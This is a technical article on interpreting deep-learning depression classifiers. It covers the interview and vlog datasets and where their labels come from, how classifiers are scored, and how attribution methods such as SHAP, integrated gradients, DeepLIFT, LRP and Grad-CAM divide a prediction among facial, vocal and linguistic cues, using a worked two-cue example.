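# Explaining deep-learning depression classifiers: which facial, vocal and linguistic cues drive their predictions

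## Depression classifiers, their data and what it means to explain one

A depression classifier is a machine-learning model that takes recorded behaviour, such as a video of a face, speech or a conversation transcript, and outputs either a label (depressed or not depressed) or a severity score. Clinicians normally diagnose depression through an interview, often with a rating scale. This takes time and trained staff, and researchers hope to use automatic measures to screen people earlier or follow their symptoms between appointments. Work on the problem grew after 2013, when the Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC), a series of research competitions, began to give teams shared recordings for comparing their models.

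Most recent classifiers use deep learning, in which a many-layered network adjusts a very large number of internal values until its outputs fit the training examples. These outputs come with no explanation. Mao, Wu and Chen (2023) reviewed 264 studies in *A systematic review on automated clinical depression diagnosis* and named this opacity as a barrier to clinical use. Explaining a classifier means tracing its output back to cues, which are behaviours a person could observe or measure, such as long pauses, a lowered head or a flat pitch. Tracing may also show that the output came from something else, such as the sound of the recording room.

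### One interview, from recording to label

In *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026) built a depression classifier using DAIC-WOZ, a collection of English interviews in which an animated interviewer called Ellie, controlled by a human in another room, asks the questions. Each interview has a sound file and a timestamped transcript. The researchers divided each interview into utterances (single rows of the transcript) and turns (everything the participant says in answer to one question). A participant averages about 57 turns of 25 words each.

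Three branches then process the same interview. The audio branch passes each utterance through WavLM-large, a network pretrained on general speech, which Kang and colleagues left unchanged. WavLM produces a list of 1,024 numbers for each utterance at each of its 25 levels of processing. The branch blends the 25 lists into one, then takes a weighted average across utterances to get 1,024 numbers for the whole interview. A final weighted sum converts these into a probability of depression. The text branch works in much the same way, but it uses the language model RoBERTa-large and averages over turns.

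The third branch uses 24 measures of the timing of the exchange, including how long each side's turn lasts, how much of it is silence, and how long the participant waits before answering. It averages each measure over the interview and feeds the 24 averages to a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of them into a probability. The classifier then takes a weighted average of the three branches' probabilities, using fixed weights, and compares the result with a threshold to give each person one label.

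Each branch loses the link between its features and a nameable behaviour at a different point. The audio branch loses it at the encoder, the network that turns sound into numbers. Before the encoder, a researcher can play the utterance and hear that the pitch is flat. After it, no single one of the 1,024 numbers represents pitch, and many of them may carry a little information about it. Pooling then averages the numbers over time and discards when each behaviour occurred, so a silence after a question about sleep and a silence after a question about someone's home town end up in the same average. The timing branch also discards when each behaviour occurred, but its quantities still measure named behaviours at the end, so the weight on "delay before answering" has a plain meaning.

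Video goes through similar steps. In *D-vlog*, Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2022) reduced each second of video to the positions of 68 points on the face, and each second of sound to 25 acoustic measures. The position of a point at the corner of the mouth indicates a smile only in relation to other points and other moments. Many studies therefore use action units (AUs), which are coded movements of particular facial muscles, such as AU12, the pulling up of the lip corners. An end-to-end model instead learns its own features from raw video, audio or text. These features have no names, so researchers must work out afterwards how the model connects the recording to the label.

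### Behaviours that clinical research associates with depression

Vocal signs of depression have been documented the longest. Emil Kraepelin, a founder of modern psychiatry, described depressed patients' speech as quieter, slower, lower-pitched, monotonous and hesitant, and later measurements largely agree. *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (Song, Huo and colleagues, 2025) lists slower speech, long and frequent pauses, lower intensity and a narrower pitch range. The best-known sign in the face and head is reduced movement, especially in positive expressions. *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Schuller and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work that identified a more downward gaze and weaker, shorter smiles. Mao and colleagues add less nodding and a head lowered more often. In language, depressed people tend to use more first-person singular words ("I", "me",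 "mine") and more negative words.

Song and colleagues report that some studies found more negative expressions in depressed people, while others found fewer. Two pioneering studies in their survey found a pattern that "looks sad" describes poorly: severely depressed participants showed less AU12, but also less AU15, which pulls the lip corners down, and more AU14, which tightens them.

Each of these cues is also a group tendency. In *The Androids Corpus*, Tao, Esposito and Vinciarelli (2023) had Italian speakers read the same short fable aloud. Those with depression took 52.9 seconds on average and the controls 47.4, a statistically significant difference. But times varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 10.9 and 8.8 seconds, both larger than the 5.5-second gap between the averages. If the times in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient would read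 more slowly than a randomly chosen control about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier can use such a cue, but slow reading alone is weak evidence that a particular person has depression.

### The datasets and where their labels come from

Eight public datasets recur in this research. They differ in what people were doing while being recorded and in who decided whether they were depressed.

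| Dataset | Language | Size | Task | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | English | 189 people (107 training, 35 development, 47 test) | Interview with Ellie, controlled by a human | PHQ-8, self-report |
| E-DAIC | English | 275 people (163, 56, 56) | Interview with Ellie, controlled by a human or automatic | PHQ-8, self-report |
| AVEC 2014 | German | 83 or 84 people, 300 recordings | Reading aloud; answering a question | BDI-II, self-report |
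| ANDROIDS | Italian | 118 people (64 patients) | Reading aloud; interview | Psychiatrists' diagnosis |
| MODMA (speech part) | Chinese | 52 people (23 patients) | Interview; reading; describing pictures | Psychiatrists' diagnosis |
| CMDC | Chinese | 78 people (26 patients) | Interview with 12 set questions | Clinical diagnosis |
| D-Vlog | English | 816 people, 961 vlogs | Talking to camera on YouTube | Students' judgement of the video |
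| LMVD | Chinese | 1,475 people, 1,823 vlogs | Talking to camera on four platforms | Students' judgement of the video |

The first two datasets come from one project. *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (2014) introduced interviews led by humans, by human-controlled agents and by autonomous agents. Researchers fit a model on the training part, make choices such as the threshold on the development part, and should use the test part only at the end. In E-DAIC, as Ringeval and colleagues explain, the training and development parts include interviews by both the human-controlled and autonomous versions of the agent Ellie, while the test part includes only the autonomous version. A drop in performance on the test part could therefore reflect the change of interviewer as well as the change of participants.

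Both datasets take their labels from the PHQ-8, a self-report questionnaire that asks how often eight symptoms have troubled a person over the past two weeks. Each symptom is scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 24. *LongCounsel-8* (2026) gives 10 or more as the usual screening cutoff for at least moderate depression. With this cutoff, two people who score 9 and 10 may behave alike but have opposite labels.

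The wording of the questions matters for explanation because a person can score 21 of the 24 points without reporting any visible change in movement or speech. As printed in *Enhancing Depression Detection via Question-wise Modality Fusion* (2025), the first seven questions cover interest, mood, sleep, energy, appetite, self-regard and concentration, and only the eighth asks about slowness or restlessness that other people could have noticed. The BDI-II, a 21-question self-report scale behind the AVEC 2014 labels, has a similar gap. Valstar, Schuller and colleagues (2014) note in *AVEC 2014* that the standard instruments for depression pay little or no attention to observed behaviour.

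A model trained on such labels learns to predict how people answer a questionnaire. If participants play down their symptoms, they are labelled "not depressed", and training pushes the model towards that answer however they sound. Among 99 studies of language cues, Mao and colleagues counted 77 that relied on self-report scales and two that relied on a clinician's diagnosis; the other 20 did not specify. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) points out that scales administered by clinicians give more reliable estimates of severity, particularly compared with forms that people complete unsupervised.

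To address this objection, Tao and colleagues took the labels in ANDROIDS from psychiatrists. They also matched patients and controls on age, sex and education. Their depression label is still broad, since 15 of the 64 patients had bipolar disorder. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *MODMA dataset*, likewise argue that doctors must set the label, and they confirmed each patient's diagnosis with a structured interview. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) instead defines depression in MODMA as a score of 10 or more on the nine-question PHQ. The group totals are 23 and 29 under either definition, so the change may not have reclassified anyone.

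Papers also describe CMDC differently. *Semi-Structural Interview-Based Chinese Multimodal Depression Corpus* (2022) describes participants who had undergone clinical diagnosis, whereas *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction* (2024) treats questionnaire scores as the label. *Depression Diagnosis and Analysis via Multimodal Multi-order Factor Fusion* (2023) reports that only 45 of its participants have facial, vocal and linguistic data.

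The vlog collections are far larger, but their labels are weaker. Yoon and colleagues searched YouTube for phrases such as "my depression diary" and, for comparison, "daily vlog" or "haul vlog". Four college students then watched the videos with their transcripts and marked a speaker as depressed if the speaker described current symptoms, for instance suicidal thoughts or new medication. Because the labels depend on what speakers say, any classifier given the transcripts receives the same evidence the students used and could score well by finding a mention of medication. He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LMVD*, used a similar procedure with videos from three Chinese platforms and YouTube. They write at one point that clinicians verified the labels, but their detailed account of the procedure mentions only undergraduate and master's students.

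Studies that name the same dataset may report different numbers of participants or use different recordings. For AVEC 2014, He and colleagues list 292 people. Valstar and colleagues, who organised that challenge, report 84, but their own breakdown (18 people recorded three times, 31 twice and 34 once) adds up to 83, the figure that *InertiaMPDD* (2026) also uses. The organisers divided the data by session, so the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. *InertiaMPDD* divides it by person instead. D-Vlog has shrunk since its release, and *DepressionAgent* (2026) reports access to only 885 of the 961 videos.

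### How studies score a classifier

Kang and colleagues tested their final classifier on 45 people from DAIC-WOZ, of whom 14 counted as depressed. Their published scores are compatible with only one set of counts:

| | Classifier output: depressed | Classifier output: not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Label: depressed (14 people) | 8 | 6 |
| Label: not depressed (31 people) | 7 | 24 |

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, here 32 of 45 (71%). Sensitivity is the share of depressed people whom the classifier labels as depressed, here 8 of 14 (57%). Specificity is the share of people without depression whom it labels as not depressed, here 24 of 31 (77%).

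Accuracy flatters a classifier when one group is larger. A program that printed "not depressed" for everybody would reach 69% on these 45 people and find no one. Macro-F1 guards against this. For each class, F1 combines precision (how many of the people given that label deserve it) with recall (how many of those who deserve it receive it):

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly included + missed)

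The F1 score is 16/29, or 0.55, for the depressed class and 48/61, or 0.79, for the non-depressed class. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.67. A classifier that labelled everyone as not depressed would have a macro-F1 of 0.41.

Researchers use other measures to evaluate predictions of severity scores. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and actual scores, so predicting 8 for someone who scored 12 is an error of 4. The 2014 challenge used a related measure that penalises large errors more heavily. The 2019 challenge ranked entries by the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 when predictions and scores are unrelated. In *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?*, the best coefficient for predicting PHQ-8 scores from facial behaviour alone within the German recordings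 was only 0.31.

### What an explanation can be asked to do

People who ask for an explanation of a classifier may want any of three things, and the answers do not substitute for one another.

A clinician wants to know why a particular patient got a particular prediction. The timing branch of Kang and colleagues' classifier allows this to be calculated directly. The branch takes each of the person's 24 values, measured against the training group's average, and multiplies it by a learned weight. It then adds the products and a constant to get a score, which it converts into a probability. Each product is an attribution, a measure of how much one part of the input contributed to one prediction. There is no equally direct calculation for the 1,024 numbers of the audio branch.

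A researcher may want to know which cues the model uses in general. The mixing proportions of 0.7 for timing, 0.3 for text and 0 for audio give part of the answer. This answer does not apply to every individual, because delay before answering might matter a great deal across the group but contribute almost nothing to the prediction for a participant whose delays are average.

Someone choosing between systems wants to know why one model scores higher than another. The usual way to find out is ablation, which means removing one part of a model or its input and measuring the change in performance. The text branch alone reached a macro-F1 of 0.63 on the test set, against 0.67 with the timing branch added. Adding the timing branch changed 18 of the 45 decisions, ten for the better and eight for the worse. The net gain is two people, which is well within what chance can produce in so small a test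 set. A list of the better model's most important cues would not explain the higher score either, since two models can rely on the same cues and differ in how well their thresholds suit the test group.

A good answer to any of these questions can still reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being a sign of depression. CMDC probably contains one. Its patients are between 19 and 30 years old and its controls between 20 and 60, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Multilingual Depression Detection and Severity Assessment* (2025), so any sign in the voice or face that someone is over 30 identifies them as a control. The interviewer's lines can also act as a shortcut. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consistency Becomes Bias* that models given only those lines often performed as well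 as models given the participant's words.

Research on explanation therefore separates faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it identifies what the model used, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. Suppose that Kang and colleagues' classifier labels a woman as depressed, and a note attributes the result to her flat, quiet voice. A psychiatrist who had met her might well agree, since both are recognised signs of depression. But the audio branch has a weight of zero, and neither the transcript nor the timing measures record pitch or loudness, so the output would have been the same if she had spoken the same words in a lively tone with the same pauses. For a model that had learned from Ellie's side of the conversation, a faithful explanation would name a question that Ellie asked, which a psychiatrist would rightly find implausible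 as a sign of depression.

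## How attribution methods divide a prediction among cues

In the timing branch of Kang and colleagues' classifier, each cue's attribution is a learned weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the training average. A deep network has no fixed weight for each cue, because the effect of longer pauses, for example, may depend on how flat the pitch is. Several methods divide such a network's output among the cues, but they can give different attributions for the same prediction.

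Most of them compare the actual input with a baseline input, which represents the absence of whatever the model detects. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify the comparison by the way people assign blame, which is to imagine what would have happened without the supposed cause. Many methods also obey conservation, meaning that the attributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline:

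a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(b)

In some attribution methods, the attributions aᵢ of all features sum to f(x) − f(b), where f is the model's output, x the actual input and b the baseline. Papers call this property completeness, summation-to-delta or local accuracy. It lets a reader interpret an attribution as a share of the change in output. For example, an attribution of 0.5 is a quarter of a total change of 2.0.

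The output to divide among the cues is preferably the score that the model computes just before converting it to a probability. A score of 4 becomes a probability of 98.2% and a score of 8 becomes 99.97%, so dividing the probability would give two people almost the same total even if one had twice as much evidence in every cue. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) recommends using the score for this reason.

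### An example with two cues

Suppose that a classifier's score is the larger of two measurements, pause length and pitch flatness, each in arbitrary units:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

A simplified model scores depression as the larger of two values, pause length and pitch flatness. Either cue alone can raise the score, and the smaller one adds nothing. One participant has a pause length of 2.0 and a pitch flatness of 1.9. With a baseline of zero for both, the score rises from 0 to 2.0, and an attribution method must divide that 2.0 between the two cues. Real networks perform the same operation wherever a layer keeps only the largest of a group of values.

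If the score were the sum of the two measurements, every method below that works from a baseline would assign 2.0 to pauses and 1.9 to flatness. These methods differ only when the effect of one cue depends on another.

### Removing one cue, or every combination of cues

Occlusion is the simplest method. A researcher replaces one part of the input with its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

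aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

Without the pauses, the score is max(0, 1.9) = 1.9, a fall of 0.1. Without the flat pitch, it is max(2.0, 0) = 2.0, so it does not fall. Occlusion therefore assigns 0.1 to the pauses and 0 to the flat pitch. The total is 0.1 instead of 2.0, which breaks conservation. The score falls by 2.0 only when both cues are removed at once, because either one alone keeps it at 1.9 or higher.

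*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied occlusion to photographs by moving a grey square across each picture and recording the network's output. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but left a ball visible, the top label changed to "tennis ball". The method assumes that a model treats the altered picture as it would a real one. But covering a mouth with a grey square does not produce a realistic unsmiling face, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may drop simply because the training data contained no such pictures.

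Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. They measure how much a feature adds to the output on average when the features arrive one at a time, over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The expression f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features arrive before i. Two cues have only two orders:

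| Order of arrival | Pauses add | Flat pitch adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses first | 2.0 | 0 |
| Flat pitch first | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Average | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The attributions, 1.05 for pauses and 0.95 for the other cue, add up to 2.0. In effect, the method splits the 1.9 that either cue could have produced alone equally between them and credits the extra 0.1 to pauses.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this idea into SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods for machine learning. They proved that only one additive division meets three conditions: conservation holds, a missing feature gets zero attribution, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. SHAP usually starts from the model's average prediction and fills in missing features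 from other people's data. For a linear model with independent features, each attribution is the feature's weight times its difference from its average. This calculation suits Kang and colleagues' timing branch.

For other models, exact Shapley values are hard to compute. The calculation needs the output for every subset of features, or 16.8 million subsets for 24 timing measures, so researchers use samples and approximations. One of these, Kernel SHAP, adapts an older method called LIME. LIME switches parts of the input on and off, then fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting outputs, giving more importance to versions close to the original. In the example there are four versions, with scores of 0, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0. If the fit ignores the version without either cue, LIME gives (0.1, 0), the same as occlusion. If it counts all four equally, LIME gives (1.05, 0.95), the same as Shapley.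 A LIME explanation therefore depends on how the user defines closeness. Kernel SHAP instead uses the weighting that yields Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with human judgement. They told 52 people that three men had together earned $5 because the best of their individual quiz scores (5, 4 and 0) was 5, and asked how much credit each man deserved. The most common answer was closer to SHAP's division of $3, $2 and nothing than to that of the original DeepLIFT, described below. This result supports SHAP's plausibility by showing that people find the Shapley division of a maximum natural, but it does not test faithfulness to what the model computes, since every division discussed here starts from the same model.

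### Adding up slopes on the way from the baseline

A network's gradient for a feature is how fast the output would rise if that feature grew slightly. A picture of the gradients for all pixels is often called a saliency map. At (2.0, 1.9) the gradient is 1 for pauses and 0 for flatness, since only the larger value affects the maximum. Because gradients measure sensitivity to small changes, they can miss a cue that has already had its full effect. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level. On the level part the gradient is zero, even though the feature produced the whole rise. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common method, does not fix this, because the product is still zero.

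Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to avoid the problem. The method moves from the baseline to the actual input in a straight line, adding up the slopes along the way:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at b + t(x − b)] dt

At a fraction t of the way along the path, the pause cue is 2.0t and the flat-pitch cue is 1.9t. The pause cue is larger at every point after the start, so the slope is always 1 for pauses and 0 for flat pitch. The attributions are therefore 2.0 × 1 = 2.0 for pauses and 1.9 × 0 = 0 for flat pitch, which satisfy conservation but give flat pitch no credit.

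A straight line is one of many routes. Raising pauses to 2.0 first and then raising flatness gives (2.0, 0), while raising flatness first gives (0.1, 1.9). Shapley values are the average of these two results. Conservation cannot determine which route to use because any smooth route satisfies it, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explains before replacing the straight line with a different route.

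Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with axioms, conditions that any good method should meet. One is that two interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines should receive equal attributions. Among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line guarantees this. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) illustrates another condition with the example of a model adapted from Fahrenheit to Celsius, whose attributions should stay the same. Likewise, a depression classifier's attributions should not depend on whether pauses are measured in seconds or milliseconds.

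But axioms have not settled which method is best. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Shapley values are also unique under their own axioms. For the minimum of two features, where the two methods disagree much as they do here, Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it is "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

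Integrated gradients takes little computation. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and the user can check the result by comparing the total of the attributions with the change in the model's output from the baseline to the input.

### Passing the score back through the network

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) work backwards from the output, dividing each unit's value among the units that fed it. Their results can therefore differ between two networks that compute the same function but connect their units differently.

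A network could compute the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where ReLU is a common unit that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. DeepLIFT compares each unit's value for the actual input with its value for the baseline. It divides each contribution by the change in input to get a multiplier, then multiplies these multipliers together from layer to layer. The ReLU unit's input and output both rise from 0 to 0.1, so its multiplier is 1. Through this unit, pauses contribute +2.0 and flatness −1.9. Flatness also contributes +1.9 directly, so the totals are 2.0 for pauses and 0 for flatness.

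This version of DeepLIFT uses the Rescale rule, which Shrikumar and colleagues found can hide one of two relevant inputs. They proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats upward and downward pushes separately and averages the effect of each with and without the other. In the example, the +2.0 then contributes 1.05 and the −1.9 contributes −0.95. Adding the direct 1.9 to the second contribution gives (1.05, 0.95), exactly the Shapley values. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, and Shrikumar and colleagues describe it as a fast approximation to Shapley values.

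LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, divides the output itself and has no baseline for the user to choose. Its basic rule shares a unit's relevance R among its inputs in proportion to what each one sent:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖwₖⱼ ] × Rⱼ

Here zᵢ is the value of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer. The relevance within each layer adds up to f(x). For the example, the rule gives (2.0, 0).

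Bach and colleagues point out that a division can satisfy conservation and still mislead. Suppose pauses add 3 to a score and smiles subtract 1, for a total of 2. A rule that divides the 2 in proportion to the size of each effect, ignoring sign, gives pauses 1.5 and smiles 0.5. These shares add up to the correct total, but smiles appear to have raised the score for depression.

LRP can give different explanations for networks that produce identical scores for everybody, a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues identify in both LRP and DeepLIFT. *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2022) uses one of several LRP variants, which strengthens positive connections by a quarter in all but the last layer. With the wiring above, 1.9 of the output comes directly from flatness and 0.1 through the ReLU unit. The variant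 divides that 0.1 in the proportion 2.5 to −1.9, which gives pauses 0.42 and flatness −0.32, so the final attributions are 0.42 for pauses and 1.58 for flatness. But a network could equally compute the maximum as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The ReLU unit's output is then zero, and the same variant attributes the full 2.0 to pauses and nothing to flatness.

### Class activation maps and attention weights

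Many image networks end in a set of feature maps, which are coarse grids recording where the network detected some learned pattern. Class activation mapping, from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), applies to networks that average each map over all positions and then take a weighted sum. A researcher can use the same weights at each position p:

M(p) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(p)

Aₖ(p) is the value of map k at position p. The average of M over the grid equals the score, apart from any constant term, so M shows which positions in the last layer the score came from. *Grad-CAM* (2016) extends the idea to other convolutional networks. It replaces the weight wₖ with the average gradient of the output over the positions of map k, and it sets negative values in the resulting map to zero.

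To apply Grad-CAM to the example, suppose the two cues are two cells of one feature map. Their gradients are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Multiplying each cell's value by this average gives (1.0, 0.95). The second cell is highlighted even though its gradient is zero, because Grad-CAM applies one weight to the whole map. The total of 1.95 also violates conservation. Because Grad-CAM discards negative values, a map for "depressed" cannot show a smile that lowered the score. The method works best for finding roughly which region mattered. It relies on each cell in the last layer still corresponding to the same place in the picture, though each cell may draw on a wide area around it.

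Attention weights are numbers that some networks calculate while making the prediction. An attention layer gives each item, such as a word or an utterance, a raw score sᵢ and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

An attention layer converts raw scores into weights, then uses them to take a weighted average of the items' contents. The weights show how the layer mixed its inputs, but not necessarily how important each input was. If the layer uses the two cue values as both raw scores and contents, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48 and the output is 1.95. If it multiplies the raw scores by 100 first, the weights are almost exactly 1 and 0 and the output is 2.00. Very different weights therefore produce similar outputs for this participant.

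Attention weights are also always positive, so a large weight can belong to an input that lowered the score, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) stress in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. In a sentence such as "I used to feel hopeless, but I'm fine now", a reader could not tell from a high weight on "fine" whether the word raised or lowered the score. Sundararajan and colleagues note that information can also reach the output by routes that bypass attention.

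### Why the answers differ and none is simply wrong

A flatness of zero would mean perfectly lively pitch, which few speakers have. Suppose instead that a typical healthy speaker has no long pauses and a flatness of 1, so the baseline is (0, 1). The baseline score is then 1, which leaves only 1.0 to divide between the two cues.

With integrated gradients, pauses now grow from 0 to 2.0 and flatness from 1 to 1.9. At a fraction t of the way, they are 2.0t and 1 + 0.9t. Flatness is larger until the two meet:

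2.0t = 1 + 0.9t, so t = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91

The score depends on flatness for the first 91% of the way and on pauses for the last 9%. Flatness is therefore credited with 0.9 × 0.91 ≈ 0.82, and pauses with 2.0 × 0.09 ≈ 0.18. This reverses the ranking, although the participant and the model are the same.

| Method | What each number measures | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fall in the score if this cue alone returned to baseline | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0 |
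| Shapley values | Average rise when this cue arrives, over all orders | 1.05, 0.95 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | Rise due to this cue as all cues grow together | 2.0, 0 | 0.18, 0.82 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Change passed back to this cue through the network | 2.0, 0 | 0.18, 0.82 |

Each row is a correct calculation. Removing flat pitch would leave the score unchanged, even though flat pitch alone would have produced a score of 1.9. A clinician who wants to know whether the score would fall if the patient paused less needs occlusion. Shapley values are better for finding out which signs were available to the model, including any that duplicated each other. Reporting that "pauses were the main cue" without giving the method and the baseline is a mistake.

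The methods also differ in how stable they are. If the participant's flatness were measured as 2.1 instead of 1.9, integrated gradients with the zero baseline would change from (2.0, 0) to (0, 2.1), while Shapley values would move only from (1.05, 0.95) to (1.0, 1.1). Measurements of pitch and pauses easily contain errors of that size, so measurement error alone may cause a complete switch in the named cue.

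### Choosing a neutral face or voice

For photographs of objects, researchers often use a black image as the baseline because it contains no objects. Behaviour has no comparable baseline. A black frame contains no face, so a comparison with it mixes the effect of a person's expression with the effect of a face being present. An average of many faces has a particular age and sex, and probably a slight expression. If the baseline is a still, neutral face, a depressed person's face may differ from it less than a healthy person's does, because reduced movement is a sign of depression.

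Silence is one of the cues in depression research, so using it as the baseline for integrated gradients can hide its effect on a prediction. It seems the natural baseline for speech, and *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) used it for tasks such as identifying speakers. But integrated gradients multiplies each slope by the difference between the input and the baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ. That difference is zero during a completely silent pause, so the pause receives an attribution of exactly zero, however strongly the model relies on it. In a real recording, the pause would contain faint room noise, and any credit would go to the noise or to the speech on either side.

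Researchers also give conflicting advice on what the model should output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero. For a classifier that gives the probability of depression, that means an input the model confidently labels as not depressed. Bach and colleagues instead measure relevance from the point at which the classifier is most uncertain. The first approach explains why a person's result differs from a healthy speaker's, and the second explains what moved the model from uncertainty to its prediction.

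Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", and sometimes using several. In their study of brain scans, Thomas and colleagues averaged the results from two baselines, one all zeros and the other the average of the dataset. Averaging makes the result depend less on one baseline, but it can hide a disagreement between them. In the worked example, the average for integrated gradients is (1.09, 0.41), which doesn't show that flatness ranked first under one of the baselines. Showing both results would be more informative for a clinical explanation.

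### Cues that occur together

Slow speech, long pauses and flat pitch tend to occur in the same people, which is a problem for any method that changes one cue at a time. Calculating Shapley values, for example, requires running the model on combinations such as long pauses with lively pitch. If nobody in the training data has that combination, the model's output is a guess, and the attribution depends on that guess.

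Lundberg and Lee define SHAP so that a missing feature is estimated from the known ones. If pitch is missing, for example, a person with long pauses would be expected to have flat pitch. In practice, most approximations assume that features are independent and fill in the missing one with values from anyone in the data. This choice can determine whether a cue receives any credit.

In a simple example, half the people in a training set have a pause length of 2.0 and a pitch flatness of 1.9, the other half have 0 for both, and the model's score is just pause length. The average score is 1.0, so a person with both signs scores 1.0 above average, and the attribution method divides that difference between the cues. If the calculation treats the cues as independent, it assigns 1.0 to pauses and 0 to flatness. If it accounts for their correlation, knowing that someone's pitch is flat raises the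 expected score to 2.0, because flat pitch only occurs with long pauses. It then assigns 0.5 to each cue, although the model never uses pitch. The first calculation is more faithful to the model. The second measures what an observer could infer about the model's output from each cue, which is legitimate but not a safe guide to which cues the model used.

Correlation also affects what the model learns. A score based on flatness could fit everyone in this training set just as well, and chance events in training may decide which score the network adopts. Shen and colleagues found low agreement between attributions from training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and suspect that redundant, correlated features are a cause.

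One remedy is to give correlated cues a joint attribution. If the method obeys conservation, a researcher can add the values for pauses and flatness and report 2.0 for the pair in the original example. The joint value is less specific, but it does not depend on how the method split credit between cues that the data could not separate.

### From pixels and frames to a named cue

In the worked example, the model received pause length and pitch flatness as numbers. An end-to-end model receives raw video or sound, so the attributions are for pixels, sound samples or the cells of a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. At the usual rate of 16,000 samples a second, a few seconds of speech has tens of thousands of attributions. *Expresso-AI* (Moreno, Alghowinem and colleagues, 2026) applied DeepLIFT to depression video and obtained 602,112 values for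 each clip, one for each of three colours at every pixel in 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels.

Many behavioural cues are spread across several frames or spectrogram cells. A slow smile consists of small differences between frames, and any single frame may look like part of a quick smile. Flat pitch is a lack of change across many spectrogram cells. Occluding one frame of the smile makes the mouth appear to jump, a movement the person never made. Sampling can also miss brief cues. Each of Moreno and colleagues' clips spreads 16 frames over about eight and a half seconds, so a blink can fall in the roughly half-second gap between two frames.

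Conservation helps with part of this problem, because attributions can be summed over any region or stretch of time. Moreno and colleagues summed the values in each frame to find which moments raised the predicted severity. They also summed them within parts of the face, such as the mouth and eyes, but these regional sums do not add up to the prediction because they leave out everything outside the chosen parts. Shen and colleagues averaged the attributions within each word instead of summing them, because words differ in length. These sums and averages can show which moments or words mattered most, but they do not separate a word's meaning from its pitch or loudness.

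Researchers need a second model to name the cue. Moreno and colleagues used OpenFace, a program that estimates action units from video, and measured whether each action unit tended to be present in the frames with high attributions. OpenFace may misread a movement. It also adjusts its estimates to each person's median expression, which might remove part of an expression that the person holds throughout the recording. Within a 16-frame clip, an action unit may be present in every frame or in none, which makes a correlation impossible to compute, so the researchers averaged over many clips. Even a reliable correlation would not prove that the depression model used the action unit. If people lower their heads whenever they lower their brows, a model that detects only head position will produce attributions that correlate with brow movement.

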